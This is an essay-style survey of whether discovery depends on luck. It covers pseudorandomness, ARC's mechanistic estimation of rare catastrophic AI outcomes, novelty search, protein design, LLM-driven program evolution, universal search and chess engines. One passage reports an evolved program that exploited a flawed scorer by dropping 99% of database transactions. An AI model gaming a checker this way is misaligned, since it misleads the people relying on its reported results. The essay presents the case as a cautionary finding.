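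A generator of this kind has to fool every program below a certain size, which may be more than anybody needs. In 2011 Oded Goldreich proposed generators that take a description of one program and have to fool only that program. He showed that these exist if and only if a slightly more general version of P = BPP is true. These generators are close to what Yudkowsky had in mind, since they replace chance with information about the problem.

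P versus BPP still appears to be open in late 2026. Doron and colleagues rely on an unproved assumption and say that constructing the generators without one would require proofs far beyond current knowledge. In a post on Computational Complexity on 24 November, Lance Fortnow still gave only a randomised method for the problem about algebraic expressions. Steinhardt argued in 2014, when the question was also open, that it should have been easy to settle if randomness were useless for some simple philosophical reason.

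### Competing with random samples

Random sampling is also the usual way to estimate an average. To find out how a neural network behaves on typical inputs, researchers run it on a random sample of them. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and a sample can miss rare events altogether. These limits matter to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, because it wants to estimate the chance that an AI system will do something catastrophic.

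ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how knowing a system's structure can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent one-in-a-million events all occur. The chance of that is one in 10^18, so it would take about 10^18 samples to see the catastrophe once. Somebody who knows about the three events can estimate the chance of each from a million samples and multiply the results, using three million samples in total. Reliable estimates would take more samples with either method, since a million samples will miss a one-in-a-million event more than a third of the time, but the second method would still need far fewer.

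ARC's matching sampling principle generalises this to any network or other program with adjustable settings. According to the principle, for every choice of settings there is an explanation of the program's structure, not much longer than the settings themselves, that lets a "mechanistic" estimator do at least as well as random sampling. If the estimator gets as much time as running the program N times, its average squared error should be no larger than the error from N random samples.

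An early version of the principle allowed the explanation to just state the answer. ARC closed this loophole by adding a second input, chosen at random, that changes the question. The explanation is too short to list the answers to every possible question, so it has to contain something more useful.

The principle is limited to matching sampling because some of what a program does may have no explanation. Suppose a program takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, and only the first ten bits affect the output. Knowing which bits matter reduces the problem to 1,024 cases. But if the outputs in those cases follow no pattern, the estimator still has to check them one by one, and if it has time for only half of them, it will do only slightly better than sampling.

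ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces a program's average output from the program's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose the only evidence about the structure is a rough argument that the average is 0, and 100 tested inputs all give 1. A sampler would conclude that the average is about 1, but a mechanistic estimator may count the 1s only for those 100 inputs and has to assume an average of 0 for the rest. As a rule of thumb, ARC suggests that an estimator is mechanistic if it avoids random and pseudo-random sampling, but admits that this isn't quite right.

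The missing definition is a serious gap. ARC argues that if an estimator still does worse than sampling after using an explanation, the explanation must have left out some of the structure. It cites *Worse Than Random* as making a similar point. But someone could use this reasoning to excuse any failure, so for now nobody can prove or refute the principle in general. People can still test whether the principle holds for a particular kind of program.

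### A network that nobody has to run

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for a simple kind of neural network whose neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results, and typically passes on the total if it is positive or 0 if it is negative. The researchers chose the weights at random and estimated the network's average output when its inputs follow a bell curve.

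For one neuron whose total follows a standard bell curve, a formula gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand random samples would typically miss this by about 0.006. In a full network, the totals are only approximately bell-shaped, and they depend on one another. The method therefore tracks the averages, the correlations between pairs of neurons, and finer corrections that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. It updates these layer by layer, without running the network on any input. Tracking more corrections takes more computation and, in wide enough networks, gives a more accurate result.

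Each sample of a network with n neurons per layer takes about n² multiplications per layer. Wu and colleagues proved that, when the number of layers is fixed and the required accuracy is high enough, their method reaches the same error faster by a factor of n. The proof covers a restricted set of neuron types, but the experiments used the common type described above. In networks with four layers of 256 neurons between input and output, the method sometimes matched the error of sampling with fewer than a hundredth as many operations.

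It did even better on rare events, estimating probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. This took about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, and sampling with that much computation is less accurate than guessing zero.

The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. It was about a thousandfold with two hidden layers and between tenfold and a hundredfold with four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling at this width. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the method's actual running time is often longer than sampling's, because nobody has seriously optimised the code for hardware.

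A more important limit is that the method works only for networks with random weights, which nobody uses in practice. Random weights make the problem manageable because when a neuron adds up hundreds of unrelated contributions, the total's distribution is close to a bell curve, with small, predictable departures. Training can create particular departures that matter a great deal, and the method can't identify which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply that information as "advice", updated at each step of training, but hasn't yet shown how.

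Wu and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any way of estimating an average, given a record of how the program's settings came about. They admit that this is bold. It would mean, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

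## Whether new discoveries depend on luck

A programmer who uses random numbers has decided to let chance into the search. Kruel was concerned with luck that nobody chooses, the kind a researcher needs to find something that nobody had thought of looking for. The argument in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* goes roughly like this:

1. Making a mind much more intelligent takes the discovery of "unknown unknowns", a phrase that Kruel borrows from a 2002 press briefing by Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary.
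2. Nobody can aim at such a discovery, so intelligent researchers come across it by luck, much as evolution depends on random mutations.
3. A more intelligent mind can reach discoveries that are farther away, but the next one may be farther away still.
4. A mind that improves itself might therefore slow down instead of speeding up, and further improvement might cost more than it is worth.

Kruel compares intelligence to a searchlight. Suppose each discovery doubles the reach of the light, but the next discovery is always three times as far away as the last. A light that reaches 1 km finds a discovery at 1 km and then reaches 2 km, but the next discovery is at 3 km, so the search stalls. If the reach tripled and the distance only doubled, each discovery would be easier to reach than the one before. Kruel estimates neither rate and says only that it isn't reasonable to assume the favourable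 case. Assuming the unfavourable case isn't obviously reasonable either.

Much of Kruel's evidence is about how well evolution has done without intelligence. It produced altruism, which Kruel considers more ingenious than anything people have designed for the good of a whole society, and birds that are more agile and energy-efficient than aircraft. Commenters replied that kindness often pays, and that small things have an unfair advantage. An ant scaled up a thousand times in length would weigh a billion times as much, but its legs would be only a million times as strong, so it would collapse. Others pointed out that cars and trains are faster than any animal. These examples compare what evolution and engineers have made, not how they arrived at their designs, so they provide little evidence about luck.

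Kruel's remarks about people are more relevant. He says Einstein was lucky to be born when earlier discoveries had made the time ripe, and that a noisy brain may help by distracting us from the path we were on. One commenter asked why a superintelligent AI couldn't also notice the benefits of distraction and experiment with it. The Einstein example also partly undermines Kruel's argument, because if the time was ripe, somebody else would probably have made the same discoveries before long. Luck may therefore determine who makes a discovery more than whether anyone does.

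The weakest step in the argument is the inference that if nobody can aim at a discovery, only luck can find it. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 because a stray mould had killed the bacteria on one of his plates. He could not have planned that, but he had spent years studying substances that kill bacteria, and he recognised the importance of a plate that many people would have thrown away.

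### More researchers, more luck

A commenter who couldn't accept innovation as random noise observed that there is more of it where scientists are more numerous, more intelligent and better connected, and have more time. The link with intelligence is evidence against luck, because intelligence shouldn't help anyone win a lottery. The number of scientists isn't, because even if discovery were a lottery, more scientists would hold more tickets and so make more discoveries.

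Kruel's conclusion still depends on how many researchers are looking. Suppose each researcher has a one in a hundred chance per year of making a particular discovery by luck. One researcher will probably wait decades. Among 100 researchers, the chance that somebody makes it within a year is 63%, and among 1,000 it is more than 99.99%. An AI that could run thousands of copies of itself could therefore make discoveries very reliably, even if each copy depended on luck in this sense.

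Another commenter objected that research has diminishing returns. Some universities now have more scientists than there were at any point in the 19th century, but they don't keep producing ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's equations. The reply was that society still pays scientists good salaries, so there must be important things left to discover. Salaries are weak evidence for that, since people also pay for small improvements. But the objection doesn't show that the remaining discoveries depend on luck, because they could just be harder.

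The commenter who brought up pi had complained that calling discovery "dumb luck" treats it as a black box. To explain how discovery works, we have to ask where new ideas come from and how people pick out the good ones.

### What Campbell meant by "blind"

In a 1960 paper on creative thought, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every real gain in knowledge needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of keeping the ones selected. In evolution, these are mutation, natural selection and heredity. A person thinking produces ideas, tries them out mentally and remembers those that fit. Campbell called this process blind variation and selective retention.

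In a "blind" search, as Campbell defined it, the right idea is no more likely to come up than any particular wrong one, and no more likely to come up late than early. He also ruled out using the direction of one error to correct the next attempt. A blind search doesn't have to be random. A ship's radar sweeps the horizon in a fixed order, but it is blind because it sends its beam in every direction, whether or not anything is there.

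In the guessing game, the player who hears only "no" meets this condition, but the halving player doesn't, because Campbell excluded corrections like "higher" and "lower". He argued that a shortcut of this kind is knowledge that somebody originally gained by blind variation. In his theory, people can therefore use what they know to guide a search, but they have to proceed blindly wherever that knowledge runs out.

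Campbell concluded that we shouldn't assume a marvellous discovery came from an equally marvellous mind, just as we don't credit a successful mutation with foresight. Kruel said something similar about Einstein.

Dean Keith Simonton, another psychologist, later turned blindness into a matter of degree. He measured the creativity of an idea as

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the initial probability that the person comes up with the idea, u is how useful the idea is, and v is how far the person already knew it would be useful. All three run from 0 to 1. When someone opens their own safe with a combination they know, p and v are both 1, so the creativity is zero. An unlikely idea scores close to 1 if it turns out to be useful and nobody could have known that it would.

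The main criticism is that creative people don't vary their ideas blindly. Robert Sternberg argued in 1998 that experts use what they know to generate promising ideas, as a chess master does with moves. Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* became a test case. Robert Weisberg argued that the basic composition was there from the first sketches, while Simonton found that later sketches did not get steadily closer to the finished painting. Both could be right, because Picasso could have known the overall plan and still been trying out details without knowing which would work.

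Simonton's version can accommodate this, but if an idea counts as creative only to the extent that nobody knew its value beforehand, then creative ideas are blind by definition, and no study of Picasso could show otherwise. Under the formula, a thief who opens a lock with 160,000 combinations on a lucky first guess also scores close to the maximum, which isn't what most people mean by creativity.

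Simonton found that the proportion of a person's works that succeed tends to stay about the same over a career, so people have most of their successes when they produce most. In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. That timing seems to reflect luck, but they also found lasting differences between scientists in how much impact their papers had, which luck alone would not explain.

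### A machine that outdoes its designer

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, thought that producing new ideas was the easy part. His 1956 paper "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" points out that a long enough random sequence contains every answer. For example, a trigonometric equation of 13 symbols, each drawn from 50 possible characters, takes about 73 bits to write down. If each molecule's turns to the left or right after a collision are read as bits, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation more than 100,000 times a second.

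A child who doodles might write the same equation, but would just as readily write a false one. As the child is trained, they write fewer equations because they learn to reject the false ones. Ashby wrote that "nothing is easier than the generation of new ideas" and that we should admire a genius for the ability to choose among them.

Ashby answered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select. In his example, someone who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, decides to ring Green, which is a choice of one bit. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. A designer can likewise make a small choice by specifying a test, and leave the machine to make a much larger one.

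Ashby had built a machine, the homeostat, that worked like this. It had four connected units, each with a needle, and its only goal was to keep all four needles steady in the middle. Whenever they drifted, the machine switched to another of about 300,000 combinations of settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. It stopped switching when it reached a combination that kept the needles steady. Ashby had not worked out in advance which combinations would work.

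Random variation with selection can find answers that the designer didn't know, though Ashby saw that it might take far too long. With 1,000 settings and 100 options for each, there are 100^1000 combinations. If the machine can test each setting separately, it has only 100,000 options to try, which takes little more than a day at one per second. He thought real problems often split up this way, at least partly. Random variation is therefore practical only when something else, such as the problem's structure, shortens the search.

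Ashby's argument refutes the idea that machines can't discover anything their designers didn't know. It doesn't fully answer Kruel, because Ashby had to know he wanted steady needles, and nobody can write a test for an unknown unknown.

### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

Even when we can state the goal, rewarding progress towards it can be a mistake. In 2011 the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley published experiments in which simulated robots had to navigate a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that showed the direction of the goal. An evolutionary program started with very simple networks, copied the ones with the highest scores, and changed the copies at random, sometimes adding new parts.

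In one version, a robot scored more the closer it finished to the goal. In the other, called novelty search, it scored more the farther it finished from where other robots had ended up. The program kept an archive of earlier finishing points and calculated each robot's average distance from its nearest neighbours. The goal did not affect the score, although the program checked whether any robot had reached it. For comparison, Lehman and Stanley gave some robots random scores.

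| Reward | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while rewarding closeness to the goal needed about 56,000. The hard maze had dead ends that came close to the goal, and the only way through led away from it at first. When closeness was rewarded, robots that went into the dead ends scored well and had many descendants. Novelty search stopped rewarding a dead end once a few robots had been there.

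The maze results give some support to Kruel's suspicion that people often make discoveries while aiming at something else, but much less to the idea that such discoveries are luck. On the hard maze, random scores did as badly as rewarding closeness to the goal, while novelty search, which worked through unfamiliar places systematically, almost always succeeded.

Novelty search failed when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls. The robots could then wander off into empty space, where they could always find somewhere new without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search also depends on a good choice of what counts as new. When the program compared robots only by their distance from the goal, so that two robots on opposite sides of it could count as identical, it solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. The researchers' decision to compare finishing points therefore gave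 the program a large hint. In an open-ended field like physics, nobody has set such limits on where to search, and it is much less clear which differences matter.

### Random proteins and designed ones

Proteins allow a rough comparison between chance and guidance. In 2001 the biochemists Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about six trillion proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random amino acids, and looked for any that bind to ATP, a small molecule that cells use to carry energy. They washed the proteins over ATP fixed to a surface, kept those that stuck, copied them and repeated the process. This produced four families of ATP-binding proteins unrelated to one another or to any known natural protein. Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one random sequence in 10^11 binds ATP, after allowing for those their procedure missed.

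In November 2026 OpenAI had its general-purpose GPT-6 models design proteins to bind to five chosen targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to "OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets" (UA.News, November 2026). That is about ten billion times the rate expected by chance, one in 10^11, which suggests that guidance provided a gain of about 33 bits.

That figure isn't reliable, because the tasks were different. Nobody has reported how many random sequences would bind to OpenAI's five targets, and binders for them could be much rarer or much more common than binders for ATP. The two laboratories also used different tests, so a protein that passed one might have failed the other. The 11% also counts only designs that had already been through some selection. OpenAI (November 2026) explains in "GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities" that specialised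 biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. For a fair comparison, somebody would have to put random proteins through OpenAI's tests.

The gain over chance is probably still enormous, since nobody would expect one in nine random proteins to bind to a chosen target. But the models had learned from a great deal of earlier biology, including proteins that evolution had tested. Campbell would have called this a shortcut based on knowledge from earlier blind trials.

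Keefe and Szostak could rely on chance because they tested trillions of proteins together in a tube. Someone who has to test each candidate separately needs much better guesses.

### Language models that propose the changes

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines guidance with selection. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a second program that scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and repeats two steps: a language model writes altered versions of some of the better programs, and the scores determine which versions AlphaEvolve keeps. Older evolutionary programs usually made the alterations at random.

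Google DeepMind (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One improvement was in the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

Researchers find out which parts of a system matter by running ablations, in which they remove one part and measure how much worse the system does. When AlphaEvolve's developers gave the language model the same starting program every time, so that it couldn't build on earlier successes, the results were clearly worse on the kissing number and matrix multiplication. Results also worsened when they removed information about the problem from the model's instructions and, on matrix multiplication, when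 they used only a small language model. A later open-source system gave similar results. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) attributes that system's success to its parts working together and reports that none was enough alone.

The systems' own developers ran these tests, and an outside comparison was less favorable to selection. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) spent $20 on each of nine AlphaEvolve problems using ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. They compared it with asking a language model for many separate programs and keeping the best, which did at least as well on four of the nine. A slightly more elaborate method showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run without errors, regardless of their scores. It did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on six.

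Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so chance could have affected some of these results. On the kissing number problem, none of their methods got beyond 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve reached 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more advice from experts, though. Building on earlier successes may matter more in longer searches with larger budgets.

They found a much larger effect when they changed the problem itself. For one inequality, the goal was to make a number as small as possible. AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all the methods they tested also reached 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. This improvement was roughly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's, and it came from people who understood the mathematics.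 *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve also spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

Other experiments compare a language model's changes with random ones. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to evolve formulas that fit data. When its developers replaced the model's changes with random ones, the formulas became less accurate on both datasets they tried.

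But a language model also tends to repeat itself. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models change a short program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so that selection played no part. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. The models mostly swapped details such as "left" and "right" within the same few templates. Random changes did not get stuck like this. A language model may therefore be good at improving on familiar designs but bad at finding unfamiliar ones. That would make it a poor source of unknown unknowns unless something else pushes it away from the designs it tends to repeat.

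Outside information may help with that. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports that a system's score on predicting the properties of molecules rose from 0.791 to 0.815 when it could search the scientific literature for ideas, compared with 0.797 when it relied on the language model's existing knowledge.

Newer systems leave more of the search to the model. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent decide which earlier attempts to revisit, run its own experiments and abandon ideas that aren't working. On eleven mathematical and engineering tasks, it did at least as well as every earlier system that used the same language model. *LabBook* (2026) describes a simpler system that keeps a full log of its experiments and a running summary of what it has learned. It was competitive on cost and quality across 58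 problems, and its developers conclude that discovery may not need ever more elaborate search methods. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) uses an even simpler script, which broke ten records for $28 by calling a language model once per round, without keeping a database of earlier programs.

All these systems need a program that can score the results, so people still decide what counts as a discovery. Luck affects the results more than most papers show. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about sending data cheaply between computers, one method ranked last in a typical run but first when they compared each method's best of 40 runs.

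The extra runs also revealed an unexpected flaw in how one task was scored. The task was to schedule database transactions, and one method produced a program that scored more than four times as high as any earlier result by scheduling one transaction out of every 100 and dropping the rest. The scoring program didn't check for missing transactions. Only two of that method's 40 runs did this, so a researcher who ran the method once would have had a one in twenty chance of seeing it.

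## How far more computation can replace better judgement

A patient searcher could find a better method for computing pi without being clever. A method is a program, and a program is a string of symbols, so the searcher could go through programs instead of digits until it came to one that uses the Chudnovskys' series. If that works, patience and intelligence are not really separate, contrary to the pi reply, because enough patience produces intelligence.

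### Running every program at once

Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, points out that we don't have to know which of two methods will solve a problem faster. A computer can give half its time to each and stop when either one finds the answer, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster method alone.

The mathematician Leonid Levin worked out how to divide a computer's time among all possible programs. There are infinitely many, so they can't have equal shares. His method, now called universal search, gives a program of l bits a 2^-l share of the time. In a tiny language whose only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to one. No program may be the beginning of another, or the shares could add up to more than one. Whenever a program prints something, the computer tests the output and stops if it passes. Programs that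 run forever use only their own shares.

If some program of l bits solves the problem, then

total time ≤ 2^l × (that program's running time + the time to check its answer)

This holds for every program that solves the problem, including the best one that nobody has thought of yet. Levin, in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), stated that every search problem with easily checked solutions has a method of this kind, which is as fast as any other apart from a constant factor and a small additive term. Levin recalls in *Hardness of Search Problems* that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found the result too abstract and straightforward to publish. Kolmogorov agreed to support it only if Levin added a second result, that several search problems are as hard as any other. That second result became famous as one of the first proofs that problems are NP-complete.

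If P equals NP, universal search already finds solutions to every problem in NP efficiently, as theorists define efficiency. Nobody would have to discover the fast algorithm, because universal search would be running it along with every other program.

### What an insight costs

The catch is the factor of 2^l. Suppose the program we need would take one second to run and check.

| Length of the program | Limit on the time for universal search |
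|---|---|
| 20 bits | 12 days |
| 30 bits | 34 years |
| 40 bits | 35,000 years |
| 1,000 bits | 3 × 10^293 years |

Most useful programs are longer than 1,000 bits. Unless a shorter program happens to solve the problem first, brute-force search has no realistic chance of finding one that long, because all the computing in the observable universe so far would be enough to search only about 399 bits.

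The formula also shows how universal search trades running time against the insight built into a program, measured by the program's length in bits. The search reaches a 30-bit program that runs for 2^30 steps at about the same time as a 50-bit program that runs for 2^10 steps, since both take about 2^60 steps of searching. An extra bit of program is therefore worth adding only if it at least halves the running time.

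The number of bits in an insight depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for the Chudnovsky series, the program for pi would be very short. Theorists don't worry about this much, because switching languages changes the length of the shortest program for any task by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator. But if a switch adds 100 bits, the search takes about 10^30 times as long. A well-chosen language therefore gives the searcher a good part of the answer before the search begins.

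*Exorcizing the Speed Prior?*, a post about search and intelligent programs, assumes that each bit of built-in knowledge always halves the search. The post itself calls this argument "very fake", and a commenter found a good counterexample. Suppose we have n unknowns, each either 0 or 1, and n equations that involve only addition. Brute force tries up to 2^n combinations. The method taught in school, which combines equations to eliminate one unknown at a time, takes about n³ steps. Its description doesn't get longer as n grows, so a fixed number of bits of insight can save an unlimited amount of work.

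This helps universal search in theory, because having to find the elimination method slows it by a fixed factor, however many unknowns there are. If the method took 1,000 bits to write down, universal search would overtake brute force at about 1,030 unknowns, but neither would ever finish a problem of that size.

More computation helps much more when an insight comes in pieces. If a 1,000-bit program consists of 50 parts of 20 bits each, and the searcher can test and keep each part separately, it has to try only about 52 million possibilities (50 × 2^20). The computer scientist Schmidhuber designed a version of universal search that solves a series of tasks and reuses the solutions to earlier ones. Ashby's machine with separately testable settings relied on the same saving. The history of pi looks a bit like this too, since Gregory's series was useful before Machin improved on it. But somebody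 has to arrange the tasks in a helpful order, or they have to come in one by luck.

Universal search also needs a quick way to check answers, and there isn't one for the ten-billionth digit of pi. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, got around this by searching for proofs. The computer spends 10% of its time searching for proofs that a program always gives the right answer within a stated time. It spends another 10% working out which of the proven programs has the shortest stated time for the problem at hand, and 80% running that program. Apart from some delays, it takes at most five times as long as the best program with such a proof.

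So Hutter's procedure from 2002 would eventually multiply tables of numbers nearly as fast as the method that OpenAI's models found in October 2026, as long as that method has a formal proof. But one of the delays doubles with every bit of the proof, and Hutter admits that the constants are "tremendous". The time needed still grows exponentially, but with the length of the proof instead of the length of the program.

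The objection is therefore right in principle. A long enough search can find any clever method that has a short enough description and a good enough test, and the person who starts the search doesn't need to understand the method. But for descriptions of realistic length, the search can get there only in small steps.

### A very fast dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce any human insight. He called a human-like mind that merely thinks faster "weakly superhuman", and thought that "strong superhumanity" would take more than speed. He still thought speed useful, and argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would probably find some advice to give them that happened to set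 the prisoner free.

In universal search, a millionfold increase in speed makes it possible to find programs about 20 bits longer in the same time, which is two and a half characters. A dog whose brain ran a million times faster would probably not gain even that, because dogs don't carry out universal search. It would first need the idea of listing programs and testing them, which is a small idea compared with most of science but still beyond a dog.

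*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives a related example of someone who can't learn linear algebra but who, if immortal and never bored, could simulate John von Neumann step by step on an endless paper tape. The simulation would produce linear algebra, but the person still wouldn't understand it. Even an immortal mouse could carry out any computation in this sense. However, the example assumes that someone has supplied the instructions for the simulation. Otherwise the person would have to find them first, and they are presumably much longer than 1,000 bits.

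The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, explains that a speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. Bostrom says their "direct reach" differs because they are good at different tasks, but their "indirect reach" is the same because each could eventually build the others.

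This is a better version of the objection than universal search, because it starts with a mind that already knows how to do research. A fast human-level mind could study minds, try out changes and keep the ones that helped. The argument doesn't extend to the fast dog, which couldn't start such research. It also requires that the weaker mind can find each step on the route to the stronger kind of mind and recognise it as an improvement. Bostrom may be right that such a route exists, but "eventually" could mean a very long time here too.

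Yudkowsky considers a case in which each step of self-improvement gets exponentially harder, so a mind that does an amount of work w gains only log w in ability. A million units of work gains it about 20 (in base 2), and adding those 20 units to its next effort changes the result by less than one part in 100,000, so self-improvement stops almost immediately. The opposing argument is that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky finds this persuasive but admits that it is very oversimplified. The evidence also comes from only one lineage, which may have been lucky.

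### What speed can't hurry

Yudkowsky's main point about speed is that many discoveries have to happen in order. Nobody could invent the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He uses the term "serial depth" for the number of events that can happen one after another. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10^12 remarks. A 2013 processor could perform 100 times as many operations in sequence in a day, though each would be far simpler than a remark.

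More researchers can't always make up for a lack of time. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played an internet chess game against a World Team, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human minds combine badly. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the evidence a lot. Copies of an AI might combine better, since they could copy a skill instead of explaining it.

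How much a faster mind would gain depends on what limits the work. Mathematicians are limited mostly by thinking, but astronomers have to wait for telescopes, so Yudkowsky says they might gain little from thinking twice as fast. Most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking is usually the bottleneck, though that inference seems a bit hasty because an experiment can run overnight in a closed laboratory. Yudkowsky concludes that faster hardware probably won't be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion, and expects better algorithms to matter more.

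### Exchange rates from chess and Hex

Chess programs show how far better judgement can replace search. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, examined about 60,000 positions a second in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then a leading conventional program, which examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest.

For any position, AlphaZero's neural network suggests good moves and estimates who is winning. A search then follows the promising moves further. At first the program has only the rules and plays at random. During training, it plays against itself, and the search finds slightly better moves than the network suggested. The network learns to suggest those moves, which makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero therefore gained its judgement through repeated computation, but in a game where it could test each small improvement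 and keep it.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used a tournament to measure how much each part contributes. The players included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principle. The results are Elo ratings, in which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

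| Program | Network's first choice of move | Network judges each legal move | Search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds several hundred rating points to either program. But Leela's network, evaluating only the 30 or so positions it could reach in one move, came within 52 points of AlphaZero with a search of 400 positions. On these ratings, Leela's network would score about 43% against AlphaZero, so better judgement had replaced nearly all of the search. Ruoss and colleagues warn that differences in training make comparisons between programs rough.

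They also trained a network to play without searching ahead, using Stockfish's scores for moves in ten million human games. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Most positions in a new game had never come up in training, so it couldn't simply have memorised the answers. But the network could play without searching only because Stockfish had already searched to produce the scores, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days, or about 24 years, on one processor. The network was still more than 400 points weaker than Stockfish in the tournament.

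*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a later Leela network that also plays at grandmaster level without search. The strongest programs still combine a network with search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish, which now uses a small, fast network, and 3444 for Leela.

Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training and search more carefully in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, in which two players place tokens to try to connect opposite sides of the board. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until it needed no search at all.

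Whether more training or more search uses less computation overall depends on how often the program will play. Suppose training takes 1,000 units of computation and each move takes 15. Another 9,000 units of training would reduce each move to 1 unit, so the extra training saves computation overall after about 640 moves. Jones had expected that improving the program through search would take much less computation than improving it through training. He suggests that the two can replace each other so easily because search has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare the program for every position.

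Jones also found that a program with twice as much training as its opponent won about two thirds of its games. He compares this to a game where each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 and the other 100, the highest of the 300 is equally likely to be any of them, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. Perhaps the programs were drawing strategies from a pool in the same way, in which case their judgement would depend only on the number of draws. Jones treats the match as a coincidence until somebody finds it in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength also grows with the logarithm of training in Connect Four and Pentago, but that alone doesn't show that the programs draw strategies at random.

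Jones also found that strength rose smoothly with computing, without any sudden jumps that might mark a key insight. But the computing needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step up in board size. A 9 × 9 board took about three hours on one graphics card. If the rate held, a 19 × 19 board would take nearly 100,000 years.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that AI researchers keep trying to build in what people know about a problem. In his account, this helps at first, but progress then stalls, and general methods that use more computing overtake this approach. He cites chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and says that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving with more computing.

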